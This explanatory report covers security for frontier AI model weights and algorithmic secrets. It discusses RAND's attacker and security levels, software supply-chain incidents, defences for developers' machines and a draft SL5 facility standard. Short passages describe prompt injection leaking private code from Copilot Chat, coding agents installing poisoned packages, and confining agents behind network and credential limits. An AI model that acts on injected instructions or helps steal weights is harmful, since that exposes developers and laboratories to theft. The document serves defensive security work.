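The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five kinds of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. Each score is the rough chance that one operation succeeds against an assumed target, an average technology company with basic security. Anything that directly brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as success.

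A high score therefore doesn't mean that the attacker would get a leading laboratory's weights. A state can also keep trying, so a low score can understate its chance of eventually succeeding. If it made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND had encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Experts who skipped a score may have agreed with it or known little about the subject. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

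### Five attackers and five levels of defence

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for insiders, access |
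| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, tapped communications |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate. RAND put the two in the same category because a company needs to invest about as much to stop one as the other.

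An OC4 budget is only $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would barely cover their pay. That is enough only if the state already has most of the tools and access it needs. RAND points out that states reuse these, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. This is plausible, since leaked documents showed that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

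Each security level describes a system that can resist the attacker with the same number. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND also warns that judging which level a real system meets is difficult and often controversial.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that Thiergart co-leads. The task force wants US laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. It models its top attacker on RAND's OC5.

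### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

| Group | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known but unfixed flaws, zero-days |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Broken encryption, deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing access controls | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Poisoned AI software, copying a model through its answers |
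| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels, wiretaps, reaching air-gapped machines |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attacks, according to RAND. The experts thought eight of them were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states, especially about side channels and whether attackers have a ready supply of zero-days. The estimates are therefore least reliable for states, which are the attackers a frontier laboratory most needs to understand.

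Side channels also get only one entry, which covers radio, light, sound and traces left in a processor's memory. Experimenters have partly managed to read a monitor from the corridor but haven't extracted a large model from a rack of chips, yet both attacks fall under the same score.

### A poisoned package, a radio receiver and a break-in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted RAND's method to research ideas, report high scores for software supply-chain attacks at every attacker level, including amateurs. Anyone can publish a package, and success depends more on the victim's habits than on the attacker's skill. The scores don't show how much more a skilled attacker can do. An amateur can upload a package with a misleading name and hope that a developer installs it, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils. Tampering with hardware requires access to factories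 or shipments, and the experts thought it much harder for OC1 and OC2.

RAND's recommended defences don't quite match these scores. Its 2024 report aimed to put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce fixed package versions and audits of outside code only at their third level. The first level inherits a check that software is reputable, but Axios would have passed that check on the morning it was compromised.

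Defences against emission attacks, such as radio shielding, masking noise and monitoring for suspicious signals, only appear at the fourth level. This suggests that RAND sees an ordinary state operation as the first serious threat of this kind. Receivers can be cheap, and several of the experimenters used inexpensive software-defined radios, but a spy also needs a place within range, time to wait for something useful to appear and specialists to interpret a poor signal. A state can meet these needs, for example by renting the office next door and staffing it.

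Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding was necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly called it essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of secret cases, but they also come from a culture in which shielding was routine whether or not anyone had checked that it was needed, and outsiders can't tell which explains their view.

Physical attacks vary widely in difficulty. Stealing a laptop from a café takes no technical skill. In an office without unusual security, someone posing as a maintenance worker can often reach the machines. Attackers disguised as janitors once planted keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control costs about $180. RAND expects data centres to have guards from SL2 onwards. Getting past them and opening tamper-resistant hardware takes much more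 preparation. Few attackers other than states would risk an armed raid.

What a state can do also depends on whether it controls the territory where the machines are. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden, and says that protection would be significantly harder for a company if its own government used its powers against it.

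### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, such as ways to train a model, refine it after training or run it more cheaply. A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. But an insight may be a few lines of code that dozens of people need for their work, and a researcher who changes jobs takes it to the new employer without copying a file.

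The researchers list 44 vectors for stealing ideas. The six they describe as new include reading over someone's shoulder, recruiting or questioning former employees, and drawing out secrets in friendly conversation. Their experts considered human intelligence, meaning spying through people, the most important threat. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and may not realise that a detail they mention at a conference dinner is valuable.

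AI systems can leak ideas too. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to open the original file. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code from private repositories.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people or machines hold all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher there who chooses training data needs to know how the method depends on the data.

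| Insight security level | Meant to stop | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | She reads the whole recipe, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | OC2 | The recipe's team decides to send her only a summary |
| ISL3 | OC3 | The summary goes through a logged channel that flags unusual requests |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Two people approve it, hidden marks make a leak traceable, and each team has separate encryption keys |
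| ISL5 | OC5 | The teams work in separate shielded buildings, and two people supervise the transfer on a physical drive |

At the first level, a hacker who steals one employee's login can get the recipe. At the fifth, the attacker has to recruit someone on the right team or break into its building. This level of protection is burdensome, because the company also bans remote work on the recipe, restricts travel and may ask staff to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some measures at the top two levels could take years to prepare and require government help.

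Thiergart argues that extreme compartmentalisation, as used in US government programmes, would slow AI companies down too much because security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. In RAND's later study, the experts who worried about these drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real, and those who wanted strong security accepted that it would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the measures were worth it, and RAND leaves that decision to each company.

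### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much further behind. Thiergart based this estimate on contact with the companies and acknowledged that none of this information was public.

The newest public estimate, reported by the Financial Times in 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes its basis. The two estimates are similar, but they can't establish whether security changed in between, because the assessors may have applied the levels differently and neither published a list of the protections each company had in place.

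If the estimates are roughly right, an ordinary state operation would have a good chance against these companies, since only SL4 is meant to stop one. That fits Anthropic's admission that its current safeguards don't cover states with new zero-days. The estimates don't show that a state has already taken the weights. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which a leading model's weights had leaked permanently. The models were from Meta and Mistral, and RAND attributed neither leak to a state.

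### Whether AI moves weaker attackers up the scale

RAND's scale assumes that skill, money and access rise together, but AI may be breaking that link. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so even the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's budget. That price is much less of a barrier to an attacker whose AI model can find one in a few days.

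In May 2025 Thiergart could point to one striking case, in which someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Claude helped both the group that included two undergraduates and the three people from Hacktron. Both groups look closer in size to OC2 or OC3 than to OC4, so AI has probably moved some small groups up at least one level in finding software flaws.

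It has not given them a state's legal powers or years of preparation. Reaching the weights also takes more than a first break-in. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies never reached the unreleased Claude model.

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws first, as Hacktron did for OpenAI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool immediately while defenders have to test changes and get approval. OpenAI's experience fits this, since two of its laptops still lacked the new package settings nearly six weeks after the Axios attack. But nobody has measured the overall effect. For now, a company should assume that a small criminal group may have a zero-day, a possibility that RAND's 2024 scores could not have taken into account.

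### Whether anything can be made proof against a state

A sceptic can argue that SL5 is unattainable for any system that people use. US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme spent heavily on security, and attackers still got in. A commercial model has to answer millions of customers over the internet, runs on hardware from many countries and depends on more code than anyone can check. States may also have methods that no outside expert knows about. Thiergart concedes part of this, listing as an open question whether a company could run a model for users at all under SL5.

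The reply is that security doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A company can aim for a high chance that attackers fail over a stated period, such as the two years before newer models make the stolen one much less valuable. If each operation succeeds with probability p and the operations are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)^n

To have a 90% chance of getting through the period without a successful attack, a company that faces one operation can accept a 10% chance that it succeeds. If the company faces five operations, each can have only about a 2% chance of success, and if it faces twenty, about 0.5%. The goal is less hopeless than it sounds, because even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations. However, these figures assume that operations are independent, and in reality an attacker who fails can use what they learned in the next attempt.

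This answers the objection in principle and is consistent with RAND's cautious definition of SL5. It is also a reason to protect some secrets more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some research ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks, and building a shielded facility for those would make little sense.

Nevo argued in 2025 that the United States should spend two to three years developing the means to reach SL5, even if nobody uses them immediately. Nevo thinks companies won't do enough on their own because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and because the company that spends most on security could fall behind its competitors. The plan starts with a feasibility study and small test facilities that run models but don't train them, and ends with government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

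The early steps are easy to justify, since secure buildings and staff vetting take years to arrange and a laboratory can't wait until it needs them. Nevo presents the whole programme as a way of keeping options open, but data centres at that price are a large commitment. The pilot projects would give a much better idea of whether SL5 is achievable before anyone has to pay for the data centres.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

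No public test has measured how often a state operation of a given size succeeds against an AI company. Looking at other people's screens and desks is one of the few attack methods with a measured success rate. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, hired testers obtained sensitive information this way in 91% of attempts at 46 companies. For package attacks and radio eavesdropping by a state, the only estimates are opinions, sometimes from very few specialists. RAND's later study lists one of its 20 experts as having expertise in supply-chain attacks and one in radio attacks.

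The main sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Nevo was an author of both RAND reports and the argument for a sprint, and Thiergart's task force took its levels from RAND. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, public cases understate the threat, but outsiders can't check by how much.

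Nevo proposes that the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA test the defences of important AI systems every three months, using real zero-days, break-ins and deception of staff. In some tests the attackers would start with an insider's credentials, to check the defences against rogue employees. Such exercises would measure p better than any workshop could. The agencies would probably keep the results secret, but the laboratories would learn where their defences had failed.

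## Protecting a developer's machine: which measures worked and which failed

No public test has measured how well an ordinary laptop withstands hacking by a state. But investigators have described many attacks in enough detail to work out which ones a given measure would have stopped. These judgements are partly guesswork, because an attacker blocked by a measure might have found a way around it.

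### Waiting before installing new packages

A minimum release age helps because other people usually find malware in a popular package within hours or days. The malicious Axios versions were available for about three hours, so a three-day delay would have blocked them. It would not have blocked the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks, or the one in SolarWinds' Orion, which went unnoticed for months.

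daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* estimates how long 21 well-known attacks and flaws lasted. The table combines some of its figures with those from the investigations.

| Attack | Time available | One-day delay | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2026 | 3 hours | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Solana web3.js, 2024 | 5 hours | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
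| Mastra, 2026 | About 6 hours | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | 1 to 2 days | Unreliable | Blocks | Blocks |
| torchtriton, 2022 | 5 days | Fails | Fails | Blocks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Ultralytics makes software for recognising objects in images, and torchtriton was a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch's test versions. Both attacks lasted longer than the one on Axios, which is a reason for AI developers to choose seven days over one, though two cases are weak evidence.

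The survey concludes that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of the 21 incidents, shortened the exposure in two and done nothing in eight. On the same figures, a three-day delay would clearly have blocked eight. Both counts are slightly too high because they include attacks on Trivy and reviewdog, and the seven-day count also includes one on tj-actions. Developers use all three as components of automated jobs on GitHub, often through a floating tag like the one in OpenAI's signing job. As *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* explains, an attacker can move such a tag to new code without publishing a new package, so a package manager's delay doesn't apply. Referring to the component by its commit hash instead of a tag does prevent this.

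Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, which appears to be the same informal survey, so the two sources don't confirm each other. In a smaller count by William Woodruff, described in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. Most of the adopters chose seven days, but the study covered their settings and not the results. Nobody seems to have compared infections among developers who wait and developers who don't.

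*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on less careful people installing the malware first. The objection partly holds for XZ Utils, because Freund found the backdoor only by running it. It is weaker for conspicuous attacks, because security companies scan new packages whether or not anyone has fallen victim. Outsiders noticed both the Axios and the TanStack malware within an hour.

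For someone worried about states, the bigger weakness of waiting a week to install new releases is that quiet attacks last longer. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google still sees few attacks on a company's own source code or update system, and that most of the recent ones were espionage against a small number of victims. In one case, attackers controlled the update servers of Notepad++, a text editor popular with programmers, from June to December 2025, so a week's delay would have made little difference. A delay also does little against obscure packages that nobody examines. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

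### The cost of delaying a repair

Waiting also delays security fixes. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers were already using about 23% of the exploited flaws on its list when the flaws became public. Dependabot therefore exempts security fixes from its delay. Package managers usually let a developer exempt a version by hand, and pnpm (2025) describes a newsroom that does this after reviewing the release.

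Exempting security fixes from an update delay works only if somebody has labelled them as security fixes. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, studied 832 flaws in Java packages and found that 43% of the fixes carried no public sign of their purpose. Where they could establish the dates, about 82% of the repaired versions came out before the flaw appeared in the main US database. Until the flaw is listed there, an automatic tool may treat the repair as an ordinary update and delay it.

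Three days is still short compared with how long most projects take to update. Hasan and colleagues found a median wait of 10.4 days for projects that had Dependabot propose ordinary updates and 110.6 days for those without Dependabot. Projects that use the tool may also be better run in other ways, so it may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who waits a week and then updates regularly will probably have fewer unfixed flaws than one who sets no delay but rarely updates.

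The setting has to work on every machine. OpenAI said the two devices infected in the TanStack attack lacked new settings that "would have prevented the download". This is very likely true of the minimum release age, since the malicious packages were new, but it is a claim about what would have happened, not a test result. A few cases of the settings blocking the packages on other computers would be much better evidence, but OpenAI didn't say whether there were any, or how many of its other computers already had the settings.

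Vanderlee and Carrera warn that older package managers silently ignore the setting. Developers can check whether it works by trying to install a harmless package released that day.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A minimum release age makes no judgement about where a package came from. A provenance attestation does, and for an npm package built on GitHub it works roughly as follows:

1. The release job asks GitHub for a short-lived token that names the project, the job and the branch of the code.
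2. The job presents this token to Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
3. The job signs a statement that contains a fingerprint of the package and a description of the build, and npm publishes the statement with the package.
4. The user's computer calculates the package's fingerprint again, compares it with the statement and checks the signature.

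A successful check proves that something with the release job's identity signed this exact file. An impostor who uploads an imitation from outside the job can't produce such a signature for the real project. But the check doesn't establish whose code was running in the job. The attacker who compromised TanStack was already running code there, took the token from memory and used it to sign and publish malware. The resulting attestations correctly named the project and the job.

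npm's attestations reach Level 2 of SLSA, a standard for secure builds. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) rejects several reports that the TanStack packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authentic record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from tampering with another's cache and to keep the signing key out of the build's reach. TanStack's attacker depended on both of these protections being absent, so a service that met Level 3 would have blocked this route.

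Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended in failure. SLSA points out that an alarm for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the malware within minutes, although a more careful attacker wouldn't break the tests. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (August 2026) reported ten more malicious versions with valid attestations.

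The link between a package and its project can also fail. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes how someone could claim an abandoned project name that npm still trusted. GitHub now cancels such links after 48 hours if nobody has confirmed them.

Attestations are more useful for spotting a change. The package manager pnpm can refuse a version that has weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. Weaker proof often means someone published the version from a personal computer with a stolen password. This check could have flagged the Mastra packages if their earlier versions carried attestations.

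### Pinned versions, install scripts and independent rebuilds

Pinning a package means requiring one exact version of it. Developers often pin only the packages they chose themselves, and not the many others those packages bring in. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of npm updates and found that, for projects with 498 or more packages in total, this partial pinning doesn't reduce the risk from malicious updates and can increase it. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the study were that large. Pinned versions often conflict with the versions other packages require, so npm installs extra copies, which can bring in more unpinned packages.

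A lock file works better because it records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in. A developer who installed only from a lock file written before March 31 would not have received the malicious Axios. The protection ends when someone updates the file, so it helps to use a minimum release age as well.

Disabling install scripts stops malware that runs as soon as npm downloads a package, and would have stopped the first stage of both the Axios and Mastra malware. npm has disabled these scripts by default since version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Version 12 also refuses packages fetched directly from code repositories. Such packages could run code during installation even with scripts disabled, as GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026)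 had reported.

Attackers can instead hide malware in the code that the developer means to use. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that started its malware when a program stored an item in a list. The security company Checkmarx saw this as a response to npm's new default, but that is uncertain. The package first appeared on June 18, before npm version 12 came out, though GitHub had announced the change that month. The package stayed online for up to three months, so a seven-day delay would not have helped either.

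An independent rebuild can show that a finished program doesn't match its source. If someone had built the TanStack packages from the public code on a clean machine, the result would have differed from the malicious files. The same comparison would have exposed the extra script in the XZ Utils release archive. SolarWinds could have caught the backdoor in Orion this way, but outsiders couldn't, because they didn't have the source. Rebuilding doesn't help when the source is malicious or when both builds use the same tampered tool. Many packages can't yet be rebuilt bit for bit, so few developers can rely on this method today.

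### Hardware login keys and short-lived credentials

Five of the 18 cases in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* began with phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving up a login. In one of the five, it is unclear whether the phishing succeeded. One victim had a second factor, a six-digit code from an app, but typed the code into the attackers' site. A hardware login key prevents this because it ties its response to the website's address, so the attackers get nothing they can use on the real site.

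Hardware security keys are one of the few measures with a published success rate. In 2019 Google reported that text-message codes had stopped 76% of targeted attacks on its users' accounts, phone prompts had stopped 90%, and hardware keys had stopped all of them. Google sells such keys, and not all the attackers it studied were states, but the ranking is consistent with how each method works.

A hardware key protects much less once an attacker controls the computer, as in the Axios case. Requiring a new touch of the key for every release is stronger, and npm is moving towards this. GitHub says that around January 2027, tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly. That would close the gap Mastra blamed for the attack on it.

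Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them after a theft. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker copied about 170 private code repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, on May 22. CrowdSec blames a token that the TanStack malware had taken from an employee's laptop. The employee had since left, but the company had kept the account open so that they could finish some work. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that tokens expire after at most seven days. If this one had been stolen on May 11, the day of the TanStack attack, it would then have expired by May 18, before the attacker copied the repositories.

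Expiry doesn't stop a fast thief. TanStack's publishing token was short-lived, and the attacker used it straight away.

### Separate computers, virtual machines and phones

Most of these measures are meant to keep malware out, while separation limits what malware can reach once it gets in. The simplest version is a second laptop for unfamiliar software, with no email, passwords or work accounts on it.

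A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs, does something similar on one device. Qubes OS is a free operating system built around virtual machines. A developer can read email in one, keep passwords in another that has no network connection, and try a new package in a temporary one that disappears afterwards. The temporary machine would not have contained the browsing history or cryptocurrency wallets that the Mastra malware looked for.

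Qubes virtual machines can't easily use a graphics chip, so someone who trains AI models may have to rent a server. Malware can also escape through a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machines, and Qubes can't fully protect against malicious firmware. There are no public figures on how often Qubes users get hacked, and such figures would be hard to interpret because people who choose Qubes tend to be careful anyway.

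Containers, which many developers use for the same purpose, are a weaker barrier because they share the core of the operating system. Temporary machines also fail if something carries data from one to the next. GitHub discards its hosted build machines after every job, but the attack on TanStack got around this through the shared cache.

Phones need protection too, because they receive login prompts and can record conversations. Apple's Lockdown Mode turns off features that spyware often exploits, including most types of message attachment and some web technologies. Android's Advanced Protection has a similar purpose. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined attacks with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. For one of NSO's methods, it found no successful attack on an iPhone with Lockdown Mode on. This is encouraging evidence that the mode works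 against expensive spyware bought by states, though the investigators could have missed a successful attack. Lockdown Mode is free, and its main drawback is that some websites and attachments stop working properly.

### Coding agents that install packages

A coding agent can accidentally undo a developer's precautions. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that updated the lock file of a machine-learning experiment by itself. The new file included a poisoned version of LiteLLM, so the malware ran. The company's security software wasn't monitoring the experiment, and someone noticed only because the computer was unusually busy. Vanderlee and Carrera mention another case, in which an agent helped add a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Koreans, to a real cryptocurrency trading project.

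Malware can also exploit AI agents. *Dependency cooldowns* describes a package attack that tried to explore the victim's machine using AI tools already installed on it.

Telling an agent not to install unknown packages is a weak defence, because the agent may misjudge a package or follow instructions hidden in a web page. Limiting what the agent can reach is safer. The agent can run in a virtual machine that contains one project and none of the developer's other files. Rules set outside that machine can block all connections except those to the model's provider and an approved source of packages. GitGuardian warns that an agent may turn to a public registry even if the company normally uses a private one, so a setting the agent can change is not enough to keep it on the approved source.

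The agent also shouldn't hold valuable credentials. A small program outside the virtual machine can hold the key and add it to each approved request. Malware inside the virtual machine could then misuse the key while the malware was running, but could not copy it. The agent doesn't need rights to publish software, and a person can review any change to the lock file before it takes effect.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code's access to files and the network had reduced its permission requests by 84% in internal use. People may read the remaining requests more carefully, but no public study has measured how many attacks confinement stops. A confined agent can also still write harmful code into the project, which the developer may later run on an unprotected machine.

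### When to worry about emissions

Radio shielding is a poor purchase for someone whose laptop still runs every new package immediately. It is worth considering once the ordinary defences are in place, if a state would want the person's work for years and strangers can get within a few tens of metres of the screen. RAND similarly introduces emission defences in its scale only at the level meant to stop a standard state operation.

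Several precautions cost little or nothing and should come first. The most useful is to choose a room away from the street and from walls shared with other tenants. In open air, quadrupling the distance cuts the received power to a sixteenth, so moving a desk from 3 metres to 12 metres away from a shared wall weakens the signal more than a few sheets of plasterboard would. Even 12 metres doesn't guarantee safety, because researchers recovered some words from an HDMI cable at that distance.

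Phones and smart speakers should stay out of the room during sensitive conversations and typing, because malware can turn them into microphones. Using the laptop's own screen avoids the external cable, and a password manager leaves fewer typed passwords to overhear. If an external monitor is necessary, an undamaged, shielded cable is a cheap improvement. A shielded room is worth paying for only after a site assessment, and usually only for an organisation.

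### A plan for an independent researcher

1. Put hardware login keys on email, the password manager and the code-hosting account. Buy two in case one gets lost, and remove text-message codes where the service allows it. The hackers who posed as AI insiders wanted email passwords, so this comes first.
2. Turn on automatic updates for the operating system, the browser and the phone. Use the phone's lockdown mode as well if a state has a plausible reason to be interested.
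3. Set a minimum release age of seven days, install from a lock file and keep install scripts off. This takes a few minutes and costs nothing.
4. Open unfamiliar packages, model files and attachments on a second laptop or in a virtual machine with no personal logins. Run coding agents there too, with a spending limit on their keys.
5. Keep a backup on a disk that is normally unplugged, so that malware can't delete it.

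A researcher with little time should take the first three measures. They address the attacks most likely to reach an individual, and none requires much technical knowledge.

### A plan for a ten-person company

1. Give everyone hardware keys, and close a departing employee's accounts on the last day. CrowdSec's loss shows why an exception for unfinished work is risky.
2. Send all package downloads through one gate, so that protection doesn't depend on ten people's settings. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes a service that can filter by age, attestation, install scripts and known malware.
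3. Protect the release job. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has turned off its caches, fixed every component to a commit hash and removed the trigger that let a stranger's code run. A small company can copy these changes, and also require a second person to approve each release with a hardware key.
4. Replace permanent tokens with short-lived ones, and list those that remain, with an owner for each. The list will save hours after a break-in.
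5. Provide a confined environment for coding agents that is easy to use, so that staff don't run experiments outside it.
6. Store login and code-access records where an intruder can't delete them. CrowdSec could find no trace of the stolen token in the GitHub records it could check.

Package controls come before most credential work because one setting can cover the whole company within a day. Replacing tokens usually takes longer and can break existing tools.

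### A plan for an engineer with access to weights

1. Use a separate computer for any task that can reach the weights, with no email, coding agent or public packages on it. The laboratory should also ensure that one person's credentials are never enough to copy a whole model.
2. Do everyday development on a company server that gets its packages from a reviewed internal collection. A poisoned package then runs on a machine that the security team can watch and replace.
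3. Be suspicious of unexpected job offers, workspace invitations and video calls. Never install anything during a call, and check the caller's identity through a contact found independently. Axios's maintainer lost control of the project because of one such installation.
4. Keep lockdown mode on, and travel with a borrowed laptop and phone that hold no access to the weights. Hand them back for inspection afterwards.
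5. Follow the free advice on rooms, phones and screens. The engineer is one of the few people for whom a state might go to the trouble of listening.

The separate computer comes first because it still helps if the other measures fail. An engineer can't provide all of this alone, and if a laboratory leaves it to individual staff, somebody will probably skip a step.

### After a suspected compromise

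A victim of the TanStack malware should take the infected machine off the network before cancelling any tokens, because the malware could wipe the victim's files when a stolen token stopped working. The victim should finish both steps within minutes, because thieves can use a stolen token within hours.

The next step is to use a different, clean device to end all sessions and replace all credentials. Email comes first, because whoever controls it can reset other passwords. Access keys for servers, cloud services, AI models and package registries should also be replaced, even if there is no sign that anyone took them. OpenAI took the same precaution when it replaced a certificate that it thought was probably safe.

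The victim should then check what the intruder did with the stolen credentials. The intruder may have added a login key, connected an app to the account, set up email forwarding or published a package. These changes can remain in place after a password change. A service provider may have records that its customers can't see. CrowdSec learned the history of its stolen token only with help from GitHub's support staff.

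Colleagues and users need an early warning, especially if the victim publishes packages, because a worm may have used their account to spread. Someone who suspects a state should keep the infected disk for investigators and use a new one. Few individuals can examine an infected disk themselves. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a free helpline for activists, journalists and civil society groups. Some independent researchers may also be able to use it.

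Erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system is usually enough, but replacing the machine makes sense if there is good reason to suspect firmware malware. In either case, it is safer to restore documents from a backup and download programs again, using a lock file from before the attack.

The victim should keep watching the affected accounts for months. Someone tried a credential from CrowdSec's stolen code in August, and the code appeared on an online forum in September, almost four months after the theft.

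## Standards for AI facilities meant to withstand a state

In 2025 Thiergart said that AI researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart's task force published in March 2026, would end this practice by confining the weights to a small, isolated part of a facility's closed network.

The draft is only version 0.1. It concentrates on things a company would have to start years in advance, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wrote it as additions to a general catalogue of security measures from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA contributed, though the draft notes that contributors may not agree with all of it.

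A standard like this is based on the judgement of experienced people, not on tests. There is no public account of anyone building a facility to the draft and then having skilled attackers try to break in.

### A researcher's request

Every terminal on a company's SL5 network must be inside a hardened area called a Red Zone. A researcher who wants to train the company's strongest model a little further on new data must therefore work in one. Her office has to meet the same building rules as the data centre, which may be hundreds of miles away. She leaves her phone outside and enters through a pair of interlocking doors, which stop anyone slipping in behind her. At least two authorised people must be inside at all times, and anyone without the highest of the company's five internal clearances needs a constant escort.

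The escort rule could be one of the most expensive in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues describe the highest clearance as one for custodians of the weights, but every researcher who uses the network has to work in a Red Zone. A company would have to either give most of its researchers the highest clearance or pay custodians to sit beside them.

The SL5 network has an air gap, so the researcher can't download her data directly. The data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software checks it for malicious code and for material designed to corrupt or mislead an AI model. People then review some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The air gap would still have stopped an attack like the one on Axios, because the installation script had to download its backdoor from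 the attackers' server. The air gap would do less against sabotage by code that needs no further instructions.

The researcher can write and test her program fairly freely in the main part of the network, on confined machines with few privileges. AI models can run their own experiments there too. But the strongest model's weights are in a Weight Enclave, a separate network inside a single building that contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Nobody may write code interactively in the enclave. Only signed code can run there, so the company has to test and sign her program first. The AI chips also check signatures themselves, so an attacker who takes over a server can't simply run a different program on them.

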